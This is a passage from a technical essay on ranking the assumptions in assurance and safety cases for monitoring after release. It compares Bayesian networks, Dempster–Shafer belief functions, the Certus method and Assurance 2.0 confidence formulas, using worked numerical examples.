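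The objection seems right, except when two branches of an argument cite the same claim, such as the qualification of a verification tool. A careful conversion can then give that claim a single node with arrows into both branches, and Nešić and colleagues allow for such shared premises. A conversion cannot add a connection that nobody drew in the argument, though some of the missing connections may be recorded in other documents. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds its network from fault trees as well as argument patterns, and a fault tree often includes a common component that the safety argument omits.

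### The test oracle

Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example in which a Bayesian network adds something the argument lacks. The argument concludes that some software is correct because its specification is correct, it passed its tests, and the test oracle (which decides whether a test has passed) is correct. The argument assumes that the oracle is correct, without evidence.

In the argument, the passed tests support the claim that the system is correct. The network's arrow runs the other way, from the system's correctness to the test results, because a correct system causes tests to pass. The specification has arrows to both the system and the oracle, since engineers derive both from it. A mistake in the specification can therefore produce both a faulty system and an oracle that does not detect the fault.

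The specification is correct with probability 99%. The system is then 99% likely to be correct, against 50% if the specification is wrong. The printed table for the tests gives these probabilities of a pass:

| | Correct oracle | Faulty oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct system | 100% | 50% |
| Faulty system | 5% | 30% |

Bloomfield and Rushby report that a faulty system has a 33.07% chance of passing the tests, which makes testing weak evidence. Because the oracle is difficult to assess directly, they add a node for the specification's testability, which is how likely tests derived from the specification are to reveal its mistakes. If the team requires a high testability rating before testing begins, a faulty system's chance of passing drops to 13.33%. DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, similarly requires that engineers be able to verify each low-level requirement.

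The printed tables do not give these two figures. Among faulty systems, the oracle is correct about 65.2% of the time, so the chance of a pass is 0.652 × 5% + 0.348 × 30% = 13.7%. With the testability requirement, the oracle is correct 89.7% of the time and the chance is 7.6%. Both published figures come out exactly if the entry for a faulty system and a faulty oracle is about 86% instead of 30%. The software may have held a different number from the one in the report. (One possible cause is that someone entered 30 and 5 for pass and fail, and the program scaled them to add up to 100%.)

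If the entry were 86%, faulty systems would pass more often than correct ones when the oracle is faulty, so a pass would oddly count against the system. The entry also affects how critical the assumptions are. The table below gives the probability that the system is correct after passing its tests, recalculated for both values.

| What the team then learns | With the printed 30% | With 86% |
|---|---|---|
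| Nothing more | 99.8% | 99.5% |
| The oracle was faulty | 90.3% | 76.5% |
| The specification was wrong | 63.0% | 37.4% |

The specification ranks above the oracle in both columns, but the oracle's loss on failure is 9.5 percentage points in one and 23 in the other. A team that monitors only assumptions with a loss above 10 points would include or omit the oracle depending on a single table cell. Bloomfield and Rushby say they chose their numbers arbitrarily, and their argument about weak testing still holds after the correction. A real monitoring list might change, so anyone relying on a network should first recalculate at least one published result from the printed tables.

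This network is also useful after release, when a system that passed its tests turns out to be faulty. With the printed tables, that discovery raises the probability that the oracle was faulty from 3.4% to 76%, and the probability that the specification was wrong from 1% to 73%. Unlike a list of assumptions ranked one by one, these results give the team reason to check both before blaming the programmers, and to distrust every other result from the same oracle.

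### When a backup shares a cause

In the last section's shutdown example, the procedure has to work (A, confidence 0.95), and at least one of two warnings has to work, either the developer's own monitoring (B, 0.8) or alerts from other companies (C, 0.7). If the assumptions are independent, confidence in the top claim is 0.893.

Now suppose both warnings need the same supplier's detection software to work, and an assessor has 0.9 confidence in that software. Overall confidence in B and C stays at 0.8 and 0.7, so if the software works, they hold with probabilities 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 0.889 and 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.778. The chance of at least one warning is 0.9 × (1 − 0.111 × 0.222) = 0.878, down from 0.94, and confidence in the top claim falls to 0.834.

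| Assumption | Loss on failure if independent | Loss on failure with shared software |
|---|---|---|
| A (shutdown) | 0.893 | 0.834 |
| Supplier's software | not in the argument | 0.834 |
| B (own monitoring) | 0.228 | 0.464 |
| C (shared reports) | 0.133 | 0.271 |

The supplier's software, which was not in the argument before, now ties for first place. B's loss on failure has doubled because a failure of B for an unknown reason gives grounds to doubt the software, which lowers confidence in C from 0.7 to 0.39. If B failed because the developer had switched off its own monitoring for maintenance, the developer would learn nothing about the supplier, and confidence in C would stay at 0.7.

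A shared cause can raise confidence when several steps must all work. If three such steps each have a confidence of 0.9 and are independent, the chance that all three work is 0.729. If they depend on the same team and fail only when the team does, the chance is 0.9, and the team is the only thing worth monitoring. A shared cause lowers confidence when the steps are backups for each other, but in both cases the shared cause becomes the critical assumption.

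### Finding and ranking shared factors

Someone has to find the shared causes before a network can include them. Hobbs and colleagues took up this problem after a piece of test equipment was found to be out of calibration when a safety case had already gone out. The discovery cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, and those tests supported branches of the argument with no visible connection to each other.

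Their solution is to tag each piece of evidence with details of its origin, including who produced and approved it, the serial numbers of the equipment, when it was submitted and approved, and how many pages it has. They tried this on a safety case for a railway system that shows the driver speed and position and can apply power or brakes by itself. The case has 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 pieces of evidence. A program searched the tags for suspicious patterns, such as missing approvals or approvals that came too quickly.

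One warning concerned a 29-page verification report that Jane Green had approved 2 hours and 52 minutes after its submission. The program then found everything else she had approved, lowered confidence in all of it and recalculated confidence in the top claim, which fell by 67.68% because she had approved almost all of the verification reports. A careful reader could plausibly get through 29 pages in under three hours, so the warning is a reason to ask her about the review but doesn't prove she was careless. The large drop matters even if her reviews were excellent, because so much of the case depends on one person's judgement.

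Ranking each report separately would not have found this. Imagine a top claim that needs five subclaims, each with two reports as alternative support, and a confidence of 0.9 in every report. Each subclaim has a confidence of 0.99 and the top claim 0.951. Reducing one report to 0.5 lowers the top claim by only 4%, because the other report in the pair still stands. Now suppose that the doubt affects four reports by the same approver:

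| Reports in doubt | Fall in confidence in the top claim |
|---|---|
| One | 4% |
| Four, each for a different subclaim | 15% |
| Four, covering both reports for two subclaims | 43% |
| All ten | 75% |

All ten reports rank equally when considered individually. Counting each person's approvals would be an improvement, but it could not separate the second row from the third. A shared factor's criticality depends on whether it affects both an assumption and its backup. A team can check for this without any numbers by looking for failure sets whose members all share a tag. Such a tag is close to being a single-point assumption.

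To rank the shared factors, the team takes one tag at a time, lowers confidence in everything that carries it, and records how far confidence in the top claim falls. The reduction should be the same for every factor, or the ranking will partly reflect differences in the reductions. Hobbs and colleagues compare ratios rather than absolute values because they regard the confidence levels in a safety case only as starting points.

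This procedure does not correct the starting confidence. In the invented example, the starting confidence of 0.951 is too high if one person approved both reports in every pair, because the calculation treats the reports as independent. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* counts sources as independent only if the information behind them does not overlap, and otherwise averages them. Under this rule, two equally convincing reports based on the same measurements give no more confidence than one. For the few factors at the top of the list, it is probably worth adding a node to the network, as with the supplier's software, and calculating the loss on failure properly.

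Hobbs and colleagues found adding the tags by hand tedious, though they expect document-control systems to supply most of them automatically in a real project. The possible tags are also endless, since every piece of equipment has a supplier, and so does every component inside it. People can defeat the timing checks by leaving a report unread for two days before approving it. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a real safety case.

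Most of their tags describe how the evidence was produced, which suits a check before release. If Jane Green's reviews are in doubt, a second reviewer can settle the matter once, and nothing needs monitoring afterwards. A monitoring list needs tags for what the running system depends on, such as a software supplier, a data feed, a cloud provider or the engineers on call. In the cyberattack fragment, the same few people might have to notice the attack, revise the safety case and take the system offline. A tag for that team would connect three subclaims that appear separate in the argument, and an understaffed rota would be an early warning for all three.

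The indicators need tags as well. If the developer uses a dashboard from the same supplier to check that its attack monitoring works, one fault could stop the alerts and leave the dashboard showing no problem.

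## What does Dempster–Shafer theory add by separating ignorance from disbelief?

Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability theory, divides doubt into disbelief and ignorance. A single confidence value can't show this difference, because everything short of full confidence counts as doubt. For example, a dashboard may show no attacks because there were none or because the data feed has stopped. If the feed has stopped, the team knows less than before but has no new reason to think that anything is wrong.

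### Belief, disbelief and ignorance

For a claim that is either true or false, an assessor divides one unit of belief mass among three options: "true", "false" and "could be either". Belief in the claim is the mass on "true", disbelief is the mass on "false", and ignorance is the rest. Plausibility is 1 minus disbelief, so it measures how far the evidence leaves the claim open. (With more than two possible answers, the assessor can put mass on any group of them. Belief in a group is the total mass on that group and on every smaller group inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass on every group that overlaps it.)

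In the shutdown example, with new numbers, the assessor has a belief of 0.7 in each of two assumptions. The first is that other companies report attacks within a day. Records from the large companies support this, and nobody has records from the small ones. The second is that the shutdown procedure works within a day. There is evidence against this one, because managers have delayed shutdowns before.

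| Assumption | Belief | Disbelief | Ignorance | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies report within a day | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Shutdown works within a day | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

An assessor who had to give a single probability for each assumption might write 0.7 for both, even though they need different responses. The assumption about reports needs more data, which an indicator could supply once the system is in use. The team already has reason to expect the shutdown procedure to fail, and tracking it with an indicator would mostly mean waiting for that failure, so the team should fix the procedure before release and then monitor the fix.

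Subjective logic, a related system, keeps the same three quantities and adds a base rate, the probability to assume when there is no evidence. Diemert explains that the base rate is usually 0.5 for a claim that is either true or false. To convert these quantities into a single probability, the assessor multiplies the ignorance by the base rate and adds the belief, which gives 0.85 for the reports and 0.7 for the shutdown. The conversion loses information, because a belief of 0.4 with ignorance of 0.6 also gives 0.7.

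### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines independent sources of evidence about the same claim. Let *b*, *d* and *u* be the belief, disbelief and ignorance from each source. The conflict between two sources is:

*K* = *b*₁*d*₂ + *d*₁*b*₂

The rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left:

- Belief = (*b*₁*b*₂ + *b*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*b*₂) ÷ (1 − *K*)
- Disbelief = (*d*₁*d*₂ + *d*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*d*₂) ÷ (1 − *K*)
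- Ignorance = *u*₁*u*₂ ÷ (1 − *K*)

Suppose one source gives a belief of 0.6 and another gives 0.5, with the rest of each assigned to ignorance. The sources don't conflict, so the combined belief is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the remaining 0.2 is ignorance. A noisy-OR with full link strengths and no leakage also gives 0.8.

Suppose a drill gives 0.9 for the claim that the shutdown procedure works, the record of past incidents gives 0.9 against it, and each leaves 0.1 for ignorance. The conflict is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That leaves 0.09 for, 0.09 against and 0.01 for ignorance, and dividing each by their total, 0.19, gives about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05.

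This result worries critics because at least one of the sources must be badly misleading, yet the calculated ignorance has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05. A team that investigated only assumptions with high ignorance would skip this one, even though someone urgently needs to find out which source is wrong. Ayoub, Chang and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments*, acknowledge a problem with the scaling step but say they avoid it because their options (sufficient, insufficient, or either) are not independent. That doesn't seem to help here, since the drill example has the same structure.

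There are many alternatives to Dempster's rule, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details remain unsettled. According to Diemert, Cyra and Górski were the first to apply the theory to assurance arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby note that Cyra and Górski use a rule by Yager when several supports each back the whole claim. Yager's rule moves the conflict into ignorance, so the drill example gives 0.09 for, 0.09 against and 0.82 ignorance. This result is much better for deciding what to investigate. A team that prefers Dempster's rule could at least record *K* next to each result.

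### How belief moves up an argument

Ayoub and colleagues ask a reviewer to give each piece of evidence two scores, one for belief that it is sufficient to support its claim and one for belief that it is insufficient, and they treat the remainder as ignorance. They ask for both because reviewers tend to look for confirmation of what they already think, and scoring insufficiency makes them look for weaknesses too.

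How the scores combine depends on how much of the claim each piece of evidence covers. Suppose a claim says a system meets ten requirements. Formal verification scores 0.5 for sufficient and 0.2 for insufficient, and testing scores 0.7 and 0.1. If each covers all ten requirements, the support is redundant, and Dempster's rule gives 0.815 sufficient and 0.111 insufficient. If verification covers six requirements and testing the other four, the support is complementary, and an average weighted by coverage gives 0.58 and 0.16. When the coverage partly overlaps, Ayoub and colleagues apply Dempster's rule to the shared requirements and then take the weighted average.

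Any uncovered part of the claim counts as ignorance. The worked example resembles Graydon's argument that the engineers have mitigated all identified hazards. It lists three hazards but supports the mitigation of only two, and the reviewer thinks three more are missing.

| Step | Sufficient | Insufficient | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1: formal verification | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Hazard 2: fault tree analysis and testing, combined | 0.815 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
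| Hazard 2, after finding that its probability limit is justified for only 80% of cases | 0.652 | 0.089 | 0.259 |
| Average for hazards 1 and 2 | 0.726 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| After counting hazard 3, which has no support | 0.484 | 0.063 | 0.453 |
| After counting combinations of hazards (30% of the claim) and the three missing hazards | 0.169 | 0.022 | 0.809 |

There is hardly any evidence against the claim, and most of the doubt comes from work that nobody has done. Someone who saw only the 0.169 might miss this and conclude that the system was dangerous.

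Completing the hazard list would raise sufficiency more than fixing the lack of support for hazard 3, which Ayoub and colleagues name as the first weakness. With each gap closed separately, sufficiency would rise from 0.169 to 0.339 if the three missing hazards were covered as well as the listed ones are, but only to 0.254 if hazard 3 were supported as well as the other two are. The hazard list is also worth monitoring after release, because any incident that matches none of the listed hazards is direct evidence that the list is incomplete.

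A failed assumption has too little effect on the result, as with the averages that Denney and colleagues take. If hazard 1 turned out to be fully present, sufficiency would fall to 0.076 and insufficiency would rise to only 0.127, although the system would have a known, unmitigated hazard. Ayoub and colleagues argue that if one failed premise is enough to defeat an argument, a reviewer can check that premise without calculating anything. This is reasonable for a single review, but a monitoring list depends on finding those premises, so a team would have to find them another way, for instance from the failure sets.

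In *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (2019), Wang, Guiochet and colleagues also use Dempster's rule, and derive formulas for claims with one, two or any number of supports. The formulas distinguish complementary premises from redundant ones, according to *Safety arguments and confidence quantification*, a summary from LAAS, the French laboratory behind this work. The parameters come from people's judgements, and for *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (2018), Wang and colleagues surveyed safety experts to estimate them. Diemert notes that the results are sensitive to these parameters, and that the group developed a calibration method in which experts assess simple fragments of argument.

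Diemert also describes a later method by Idmessaoud and colleagues, which builds on this work and gives each support two weights. One weight sets how far the support counts for the conclusion if true, and the other sets how far it counts against the conclusion if false. With full weights, the method's formulas for "all needed" and "either is enough" give the same results as noisy-AND and noisy-OR.

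With backups, it matters a great deal whether a failure is recorded as disbelief or as ignorance. In the original shutdown example, the developer's own monitoring had a confidence of 0.8 and the shared reports 0.7. If the rest is ignorance, both Dempster's rule and the formula for "either is enough" give a belief of 0.94 that someone detects the attack in time. Now suppose an indicator shows that the developer's monitoring has failed, and the team enters this as complete disbelief. Dempster's rule treats it as certain evidence that nobody will detect the attack, so belief drops to zero. The "either is enough" formula correctly gives 0.7, because the other companies can still send an alert. Anyone who uses Dempster's rule for backups should therefore record a failed backup as ignorance, meaning that it no longer supports the claim, because otherwise every backup will look like a single-point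 assumption.

### Ordering assumptions by lost belief and lost plausibility

Wang and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis on their formulas as a preliminary validation of the method, but the same technique can rank assumptions. The analyst moves each input to its extremes and draws a bar for the resulting change in the top claim. Sorted by length, the bars form a tornado diagram. Diemert points to an early proposal to use these diagrams in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaâniche, 2015). The paper defines confidence with belief functions and propagates it with a Bayesian network.

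Belief functions add a third setting, "unknown", to true and false. The table below applies it to the original shutdown example. The confidences are the same as before. The remaining 0.05 for the shutdown procedure counts as disbelief, and the remainder for the two warnings counts as ignorance. The top claim starts with a belief of 0.893 and a plausibility of 0.95.

| Assumption | Belief in top claim if unknown | Belief if false | Plausibility if unknown | Plausibility if false |
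|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (shutdown) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B (own monitoring) | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| C (shared reports) | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Lost belief gives the same order as loss on failure, A then B then C, and is the same whether the assumption is false or its evidence has expired. Lost plausibility differs between the two cases. If the last shutdown drill is too old to rely on, the top claim has no support but is still entirely possible, and the team needs a new drill. If the procedure has failed, the claim's plausibility is zero and the system may have to go offline. A team could use lost belief to decide which evidence to keep up to date, and lost plausibility to decide which alarms require an immediate response.

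### Certus and the ventilator

Diemert argues that two experts who disagree over whether to rate a belief 0.62 or 0.71 might easily agree on a word for it. Diemert's dissertation develops Certus, a method with nine levels of belief: reject, very opposed, opposed, skeptical, uncertain, low, high, very high and certain. Each level is a fuzzy set, which things can belong to partly, as a person might be "tall" to degree 0.6. The sets lie on a scale from −1 to 1 based on possibility theory. This theory measures separately how far the evidence leaves a claim open and how far it supports the claim, so it can represent complete ignorance.

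For each step of the argument, the assessor writes a short rule that calculates the claim's level from the levels of its supports. Built-in rules take the lowest level, the highest level, or something close to the average, and the assessor can also write conditions. A condition can refer to a live indicator, so a new reading changes the level of the top claim without anyone reassessing the argument.

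Diemert compared how Certus, the noisy gates, and the method of Idmessaoud and colleagues behave as an argument grows deeper or wider. The table shows the results at full weights for a claim with five equal supports. The columns "all needed" and "any one is enough" apply to both the noisy gates and the Idmessaoud method. The hybrid formula is for supports that each help a little and help more together, and it gives a verdict and a separate confidence in that verdict.

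| Level of all five supports | All needed | Any one is enough | Hybrid verdict (confidence) | Certus built-in rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, or "very high" | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 (0.59) | very high |
| 0.5, or "uncertain" | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.50 (0.06) | uncertain |
| 0.1, or "very opposed" | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 (0.59) | very opposed |

Diemert counts the stability of Certus as an advantage, because the top claim reflects the strength of the evidence whatever the shape of the argument. This stability follows from the rules, since the lowest of five equal levels is that same level. It isn't always desirable, because if a claim needs five independent things to be true and each has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are true is about 0.59.

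The sensitivity tests covered nine built-in rules (lowest, highest and average, each under three interpretations of how defeaters affect belief). For small one-step arguments, Diemert tested every combination of levels with eight checks, such as whether weaker evidence or a more credible defeater lowers belief in the claim. All nine rules passed, within the limits of their definitions. Under the "lowest" rule, for example, changing a support has no effect unless that support is the lowest before or after the change.

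The results for the averaging rule show two limits for monitoring. If one support is "certain", the other can fall from "very high" to "high" while the claim stays at "very high", so the top claim may not show early drift. The verbal level also doesn't distinguish conflict from ignorance, because the claim is "uncertain" both when one support is "certain" and the other is "reject", and when nothing is known about either.

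Diemert then applied Certus to part of a safety case for gVent, a ventilator that researchers in Vancouver designed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ventilator uses gravity to pressurise air, and the hazard is sustained excess pressure at the patient. The project ended with a prototype, so Diemert invented the field data and some of the evidence. In the scenario, 100 ventilators each run half the time, for a total of 54,000 hours every 45 days. They may stay in use only if belief in the top claim is at least "high".

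By day 90, the fleet has had one out-of-memory error in 108,000 hours, or 9.3 per million hours, which is above the warning threshold of one per million. The top claim drops from "high" to "skeptical", and the developers tell clinicians to stop using the ventilator or restart it every 24 hours. After a software fix, the top claim is rated "reject" if nobody supplies a new system test report, "uncertain" if only the code inspection report is missing, and "high" once all the evidence is up to date. A single over-voltage event after the second release lowers it to "skeptical" again.

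This works as a ranking in words, with the system tests above the code inspection. The memory and over-voltage warnings tie because each lowers the top claim to the same level. However, as with the factory vehicle's contract, a single failure can cross the threshold during this fleet's first million hours, which take more than two years.

The scenario also treats ignorance as if it were knowledge. Before release there are no field data, so the indicator reads zero, and the defeater about memory errors gets the level "very opposed". It would get the same level after ten years without an error. Conversely, a missing test report leads to "reject" for the claim that the ventilator is safe, although the lack of a repeated test is not evidence of danger. Certus doesn't require either choice. A team could add an indicator for hours of use and write a rule that keeps the defeater at "uncertain" until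 the fleet has run long enough.

### One number for three questions

Bloomfield and Rushby object that Dempster–Shafer and similar methods try to assess at once whether the argument is logically sound, whether it has survived challenge, and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, a team deals with challenges and soundness first and calculates strength only for an argument with no unresolved counterevidence. In the example above, a soundness check would have stopped as soon as hazard 1 turned out to be present.

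The best reply is that users of these methods can also separate the assessments. Ayoub and colleagues assume that a step-by-step review has already removed structural errors and conflicts from the argument, and they use their calculation only to assess whether the argument is sufficient overall.

The case for keeping disbelief in the calculation is stronger after release, because counterevidence arrives while the system is running and it may take days to find out whether a report of a missed attack is genuine. Until then, separate figures for belief, disbelief and ignorance describe the affected assumption better than one lowered confidence value. Bloomfield and Rushby's objection still seems right for the top claim, where a combined figure can hide a failed premise.

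Another weak point is that the numbers are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs", as researchers who work with belief functions concede in *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation*. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, separate ignorance from disbelief without numbers. They call a claim true or false only if the evidence is consistent, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and its source and method are trustworthy. Every other claim is uncertain. If the justification for a step of reasoning fails, the conclusion becomes uncertain rather than false, which is also the sensible result when a sideclaim fails.

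Three values are too few for a detailed ranking. Hafver and colleagues mention treating ignorance as a probability of 0.5 and running a sensitivity analysis, but they advise against it because the results would look more precise than the knowledge behind them. They suggest that a team may rely on an assumption despite weak knowledge if it can reliably enforce the assumption, if it can reliably detect that the assumption has become invalid and respond, or if it is reasonable to make somebody else responsible for it. Every assumption accepted because the team can detect its failure belongs on the monitoring list. In their example, software looks for cracks in photographs of a structure, and one assumption is that the photographs cover at least the areas human inspectors would have examined up close. The team accepts this assumption because it can check the coverage.

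## How does Assurance 2.0 weigh assumptions by the doubts they remove?

In Assurance 2.0, confidence in a claim depends on how much of the doubt about it the team has removed. This is close to eliminative induction, which Francis Bacon proposed in 1620 for establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. The simplest way to apply this to a safety case is to count these reasons.

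### Counting doubts

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, list the defeaters for a claim and count how many the team has eliminated. In their example, the claim is that none of a program's four blocks of code contains an "egregious error", meaning one that shows up every time the block runs.

One successful test runs three of the four blocks, which eliminates three of the four ways the claim could be false. A short proof eliminates the only doubt about the reasoning from the tests to the claim. Three doubts about the test itself remain, for instance that the record of which blocks ran may be inaccurate. The team has eliminated four of the eight doubts, or defeaters, which is written 4/8. The notation is a pair of counts and isn't simplified to 1/2, because that would wrongly suggest that only one doubt remained.

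Goodenough and colleagues prefer the count to a probability because the count shows progress better. If each block has a 0.1% chance of containing such an error, the test, which checks most of the program, raises the probability that the program is free of these errors only from 99.6% to 99.9%.

Counting defeaters gives each one the same weight, however serious it is. fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, a help page for the modelling tool AutoFOCUS, shows an argument with 15 of 29 defeaters ruled out. The score would be the same whether the other 14 were all trivial or one of them was strong evidence that the emergency shutdown doesn't work. AutoFOCUS users can weight each goal by importance, but the defeaters within a goal still count equally. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) points out that nobody has defined how much confidence should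 rise when a team removes a defeater.

The count also depends on how the argument is divided up. There are only two paths through the four-block program, so if the claim were about paths, the same test would eliminate one of two defeaters instead of three of four, leaving one defeater in either case.

For monitoring, the list of remaining doubts is more useful than the score. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein examine the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. They eliminate four of six defeaters. The remaining two are that the user trials involved atypical people and that they took place under atypical conditions of use. After release, the manufacturer could check both against records of who uses the device and where. One of the eliminated defeaters, that the experts reviewed an outdated design, could also return with every new version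 of the keypad.

### Challenge first, numbers last

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, recommends basing confidence on the severity of the defeaters removed as well as their number. But the numbers come last. A team first challenges the argument with defeaters and checks that it is logically sound. (Bloomfield and Rushby describe these two steps in both orders.)

Anyone who doubts part of the argument can attach a defeater to it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that the affected claim and every claim above it then become "unsupported" until someone resolves the doubt. If the defeater turns out to be wrong, the team can keep it in the case as a comment.

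The logical check requires each claim to follow from its subclaims and sideclaim, not just be strongly suggested by them. If a subclaim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported rather than false.

This check can't rank assumptions. It treats every labelled assumption as true, and if any one proves false, every claim above it, including the top claim, loses its support. Backups don't change this, because Bloomfield and Rushby require both subclaims to be true when two methods support the same claim. In the earlier shutdown example, the developer's own monitoring and the reports from other companies would each become a single-point assumption.

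The defeaters are more helpful. Bloomfield and colleagues regard them as temporary, active only while people develop or assess the case. After release, however, the comments about refuted defeaters give the team a list of things that someone once thought could go wrong. The team can then check whether each refutation depends on something that might change.

### How much does a piece of evidence add?

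Evidence enters an Assurance 2.0 argument in two steps. A "measured" claim describes what the evidence is, and a "useful" claim states what it means for the case. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates the gap between them with a story from the Second World War. Aircraft returning from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the extra armour should go on the engines, even though the fuselage had more holes, because most of the aircraft hit in the engines had not come back.

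In the cyberattack fragment, "every attack we know of set off an alert within a day" is a measured claim, while the useful claim is about all attacks, including any that went unnoticed.

Confirmation measures show how strongly evidence *E* supports a useful claim *C*. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including one from the economist John Maynard Keynes and one from the statistician I. J. Good:

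- Keynes: log [*P*(*C* given *E*) ÷ *P*(*C*)]
- Good: log [*P*(*E* given *C*) ÷ *P*(*E* given not *C*)]

Keynes's measure compares belief in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Both are zero for irrelevant evidence. They matter because belief in a claim can be high after seeing the evidence only because it was high before.

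With base-10 logarithms, evidence that moves an assessor from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9) scores 0.26 on Keynes's measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm", and 0.95 on Good's. Evidence that moves an assessor from confident to very confident (0.99) scores only 0.04 on Keynes's measure but 1.04 on Good's. The two measures therefore rank the two pieces of evidence in opposite orders. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that measures can disagree, but they expect agreement when the evidence is strong.

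Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures to judge evidence before release, but these measures could also help with monitoring. Keynes's measure can help identify which evidence to keep up to date. If belief would fall back from 0.9 to 0.5 when one piece of evidence expires, and from 0.99 to 0.9 when another does, the first needs renewing more urgently.

Good's measure can test whether an indicator is worth having. Suppose a month without late alerts has a probability of 0.95 if attack detection works and 0.90 if it doesn't, because missed attacks set off no alerts. Good's measure is then 0.02, so a month without late alerts is almost no evidence that detection works. If a month without reports from victims has a probability of 0.95 when detection works and 0.30 when it doesn't, the measure is 0.50. Counting victims' reports is therefore the better indicator, even if the reports arrive late.

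### The 2025 formulas

Bloomfield and Rushby used to combine confidence in subclaims either by multiplication, as in the cyberattack fragment, or by the sum of doubts, which adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. The sum of doubts gives a safe lower limit on confidence however the subclaims depend on each other.

Both methods are flawed because the result depends almost entirely on the values at the bottom of the argument and hardly at all on its structure. Confidence in the top claim falls as the argument grows, so deleting a whole branch and its evidence raises that confidence. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their paper withdrawing their recommendation of both methods for general use. They still consider the methods useful for warning of weak subclaims.

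The replacement, from *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (December 2025), depends on why a claim has several subclaims. Bloomfield and Rushby consider all the scenarios in which the claim could be false, each with a probability, and work out how many of them the subclaims together eliminate. The table applies each formula to subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the subclaims relate | Confidence in the claim above | Result |
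|---|---|---|
| Diverse: independent ways to support the same claim | 1 − the product of the doubts | 0.997 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the claim | Average, weighted by each part's share of the concerns (here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.865 |
| Contained: one covers everything the others do | The highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before | Product, with each confidence conditional on the earlier subclaims (here 0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.761 |
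| Older method: product | Product of the three | 0.612 |
| Older method: sum of doubts | 1 − the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |

The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in the step's sideclaim. If the reasoning itself is uncertain, the assessor can multiply by one more factor. For example, this factor might be 0.95 because good test coverage doesn't quite guarantee that a program has no unreachable code. The factor is also an assumption, and it belongs on the list of candidates for monitoring even though it has no box in the diagram.

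Assessors or subject experts supply the starting values. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests using language models as the experts in a variation of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert estimates. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, though they could still be wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby did not design this method to rank assumptions for monitoring. The rankings below come from applying gain on confirmation and loss on failure to their examples.

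### Diverse support: testing and static analysis

The first example is the claim that a program has no unreachable code, such as debugging code that engineers have switched off. Unreachable code is a hazard because a fault could make it run, with unpredictable results. Testing supports the claim with 95% confidence, and static analysis (examining the code without running it) supports it with 90%. The sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough also has 90% confidence.

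The doubts are 5% and 10%, so their product is 0.5%, and the two methods together give 99.5%. Multiplying by the sideclaim gives 89.55%.

| Assumption | Confidence | Gain on confirmation (points) | Loss on failure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods are diverse and independent enough | 90% | 9.95 | 89.55 |
| Testing shows there is no unreachable code | 95% | 0.45 | 8.55 |
| Static analysis shows the same | 90% | 0.45 | 4.05 |

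The sideclaim is far ahead on both measures. More testing before release would be of almost no use, since even complete certainty about testing would add less than half a point. A team would do much better to examine whether testing and static analysis have different blind spots. The two methods tie on gain, but testing has about twice the loss because static analysis is the weaker backup.

A loss of 89.55 points is too harsh if the only problem is that the methods overlap. In the worst case, static analysis would find nothing that testing missed, and the formula for contained subclaims would still give 95%. Losing all the points makes sense only if the two methods together are not enough to support the claim. It would therefore be better to split the sideclaim into one about independence and one about adequacy before ranking it. The same formula is useful whenever a team can't show that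 two backups are independent.

The assumption of independence also matters more when confidence is low. With two subclaims at 49% each, the formula for diverse support gives 74%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they overlap completely, to 98%, if they don't overlap at all.

### Partitioned support: hazards with different weights

In the second example, the top claim covers two hazards and a third category for everything else, such as both hazards occurring together. Each category's weight is its share of the total risk.

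| Category | Weight | Confidence | Gain on confirmation (points) | Loss on failure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard 1 alone | 60% | 90% | 6.0 | 54.0 |
| Hazard 2 alone | 30% | 95% | 1.5 | 28.5 |
| Other cases | 10% | 80% | 2.0 | 8.0 |

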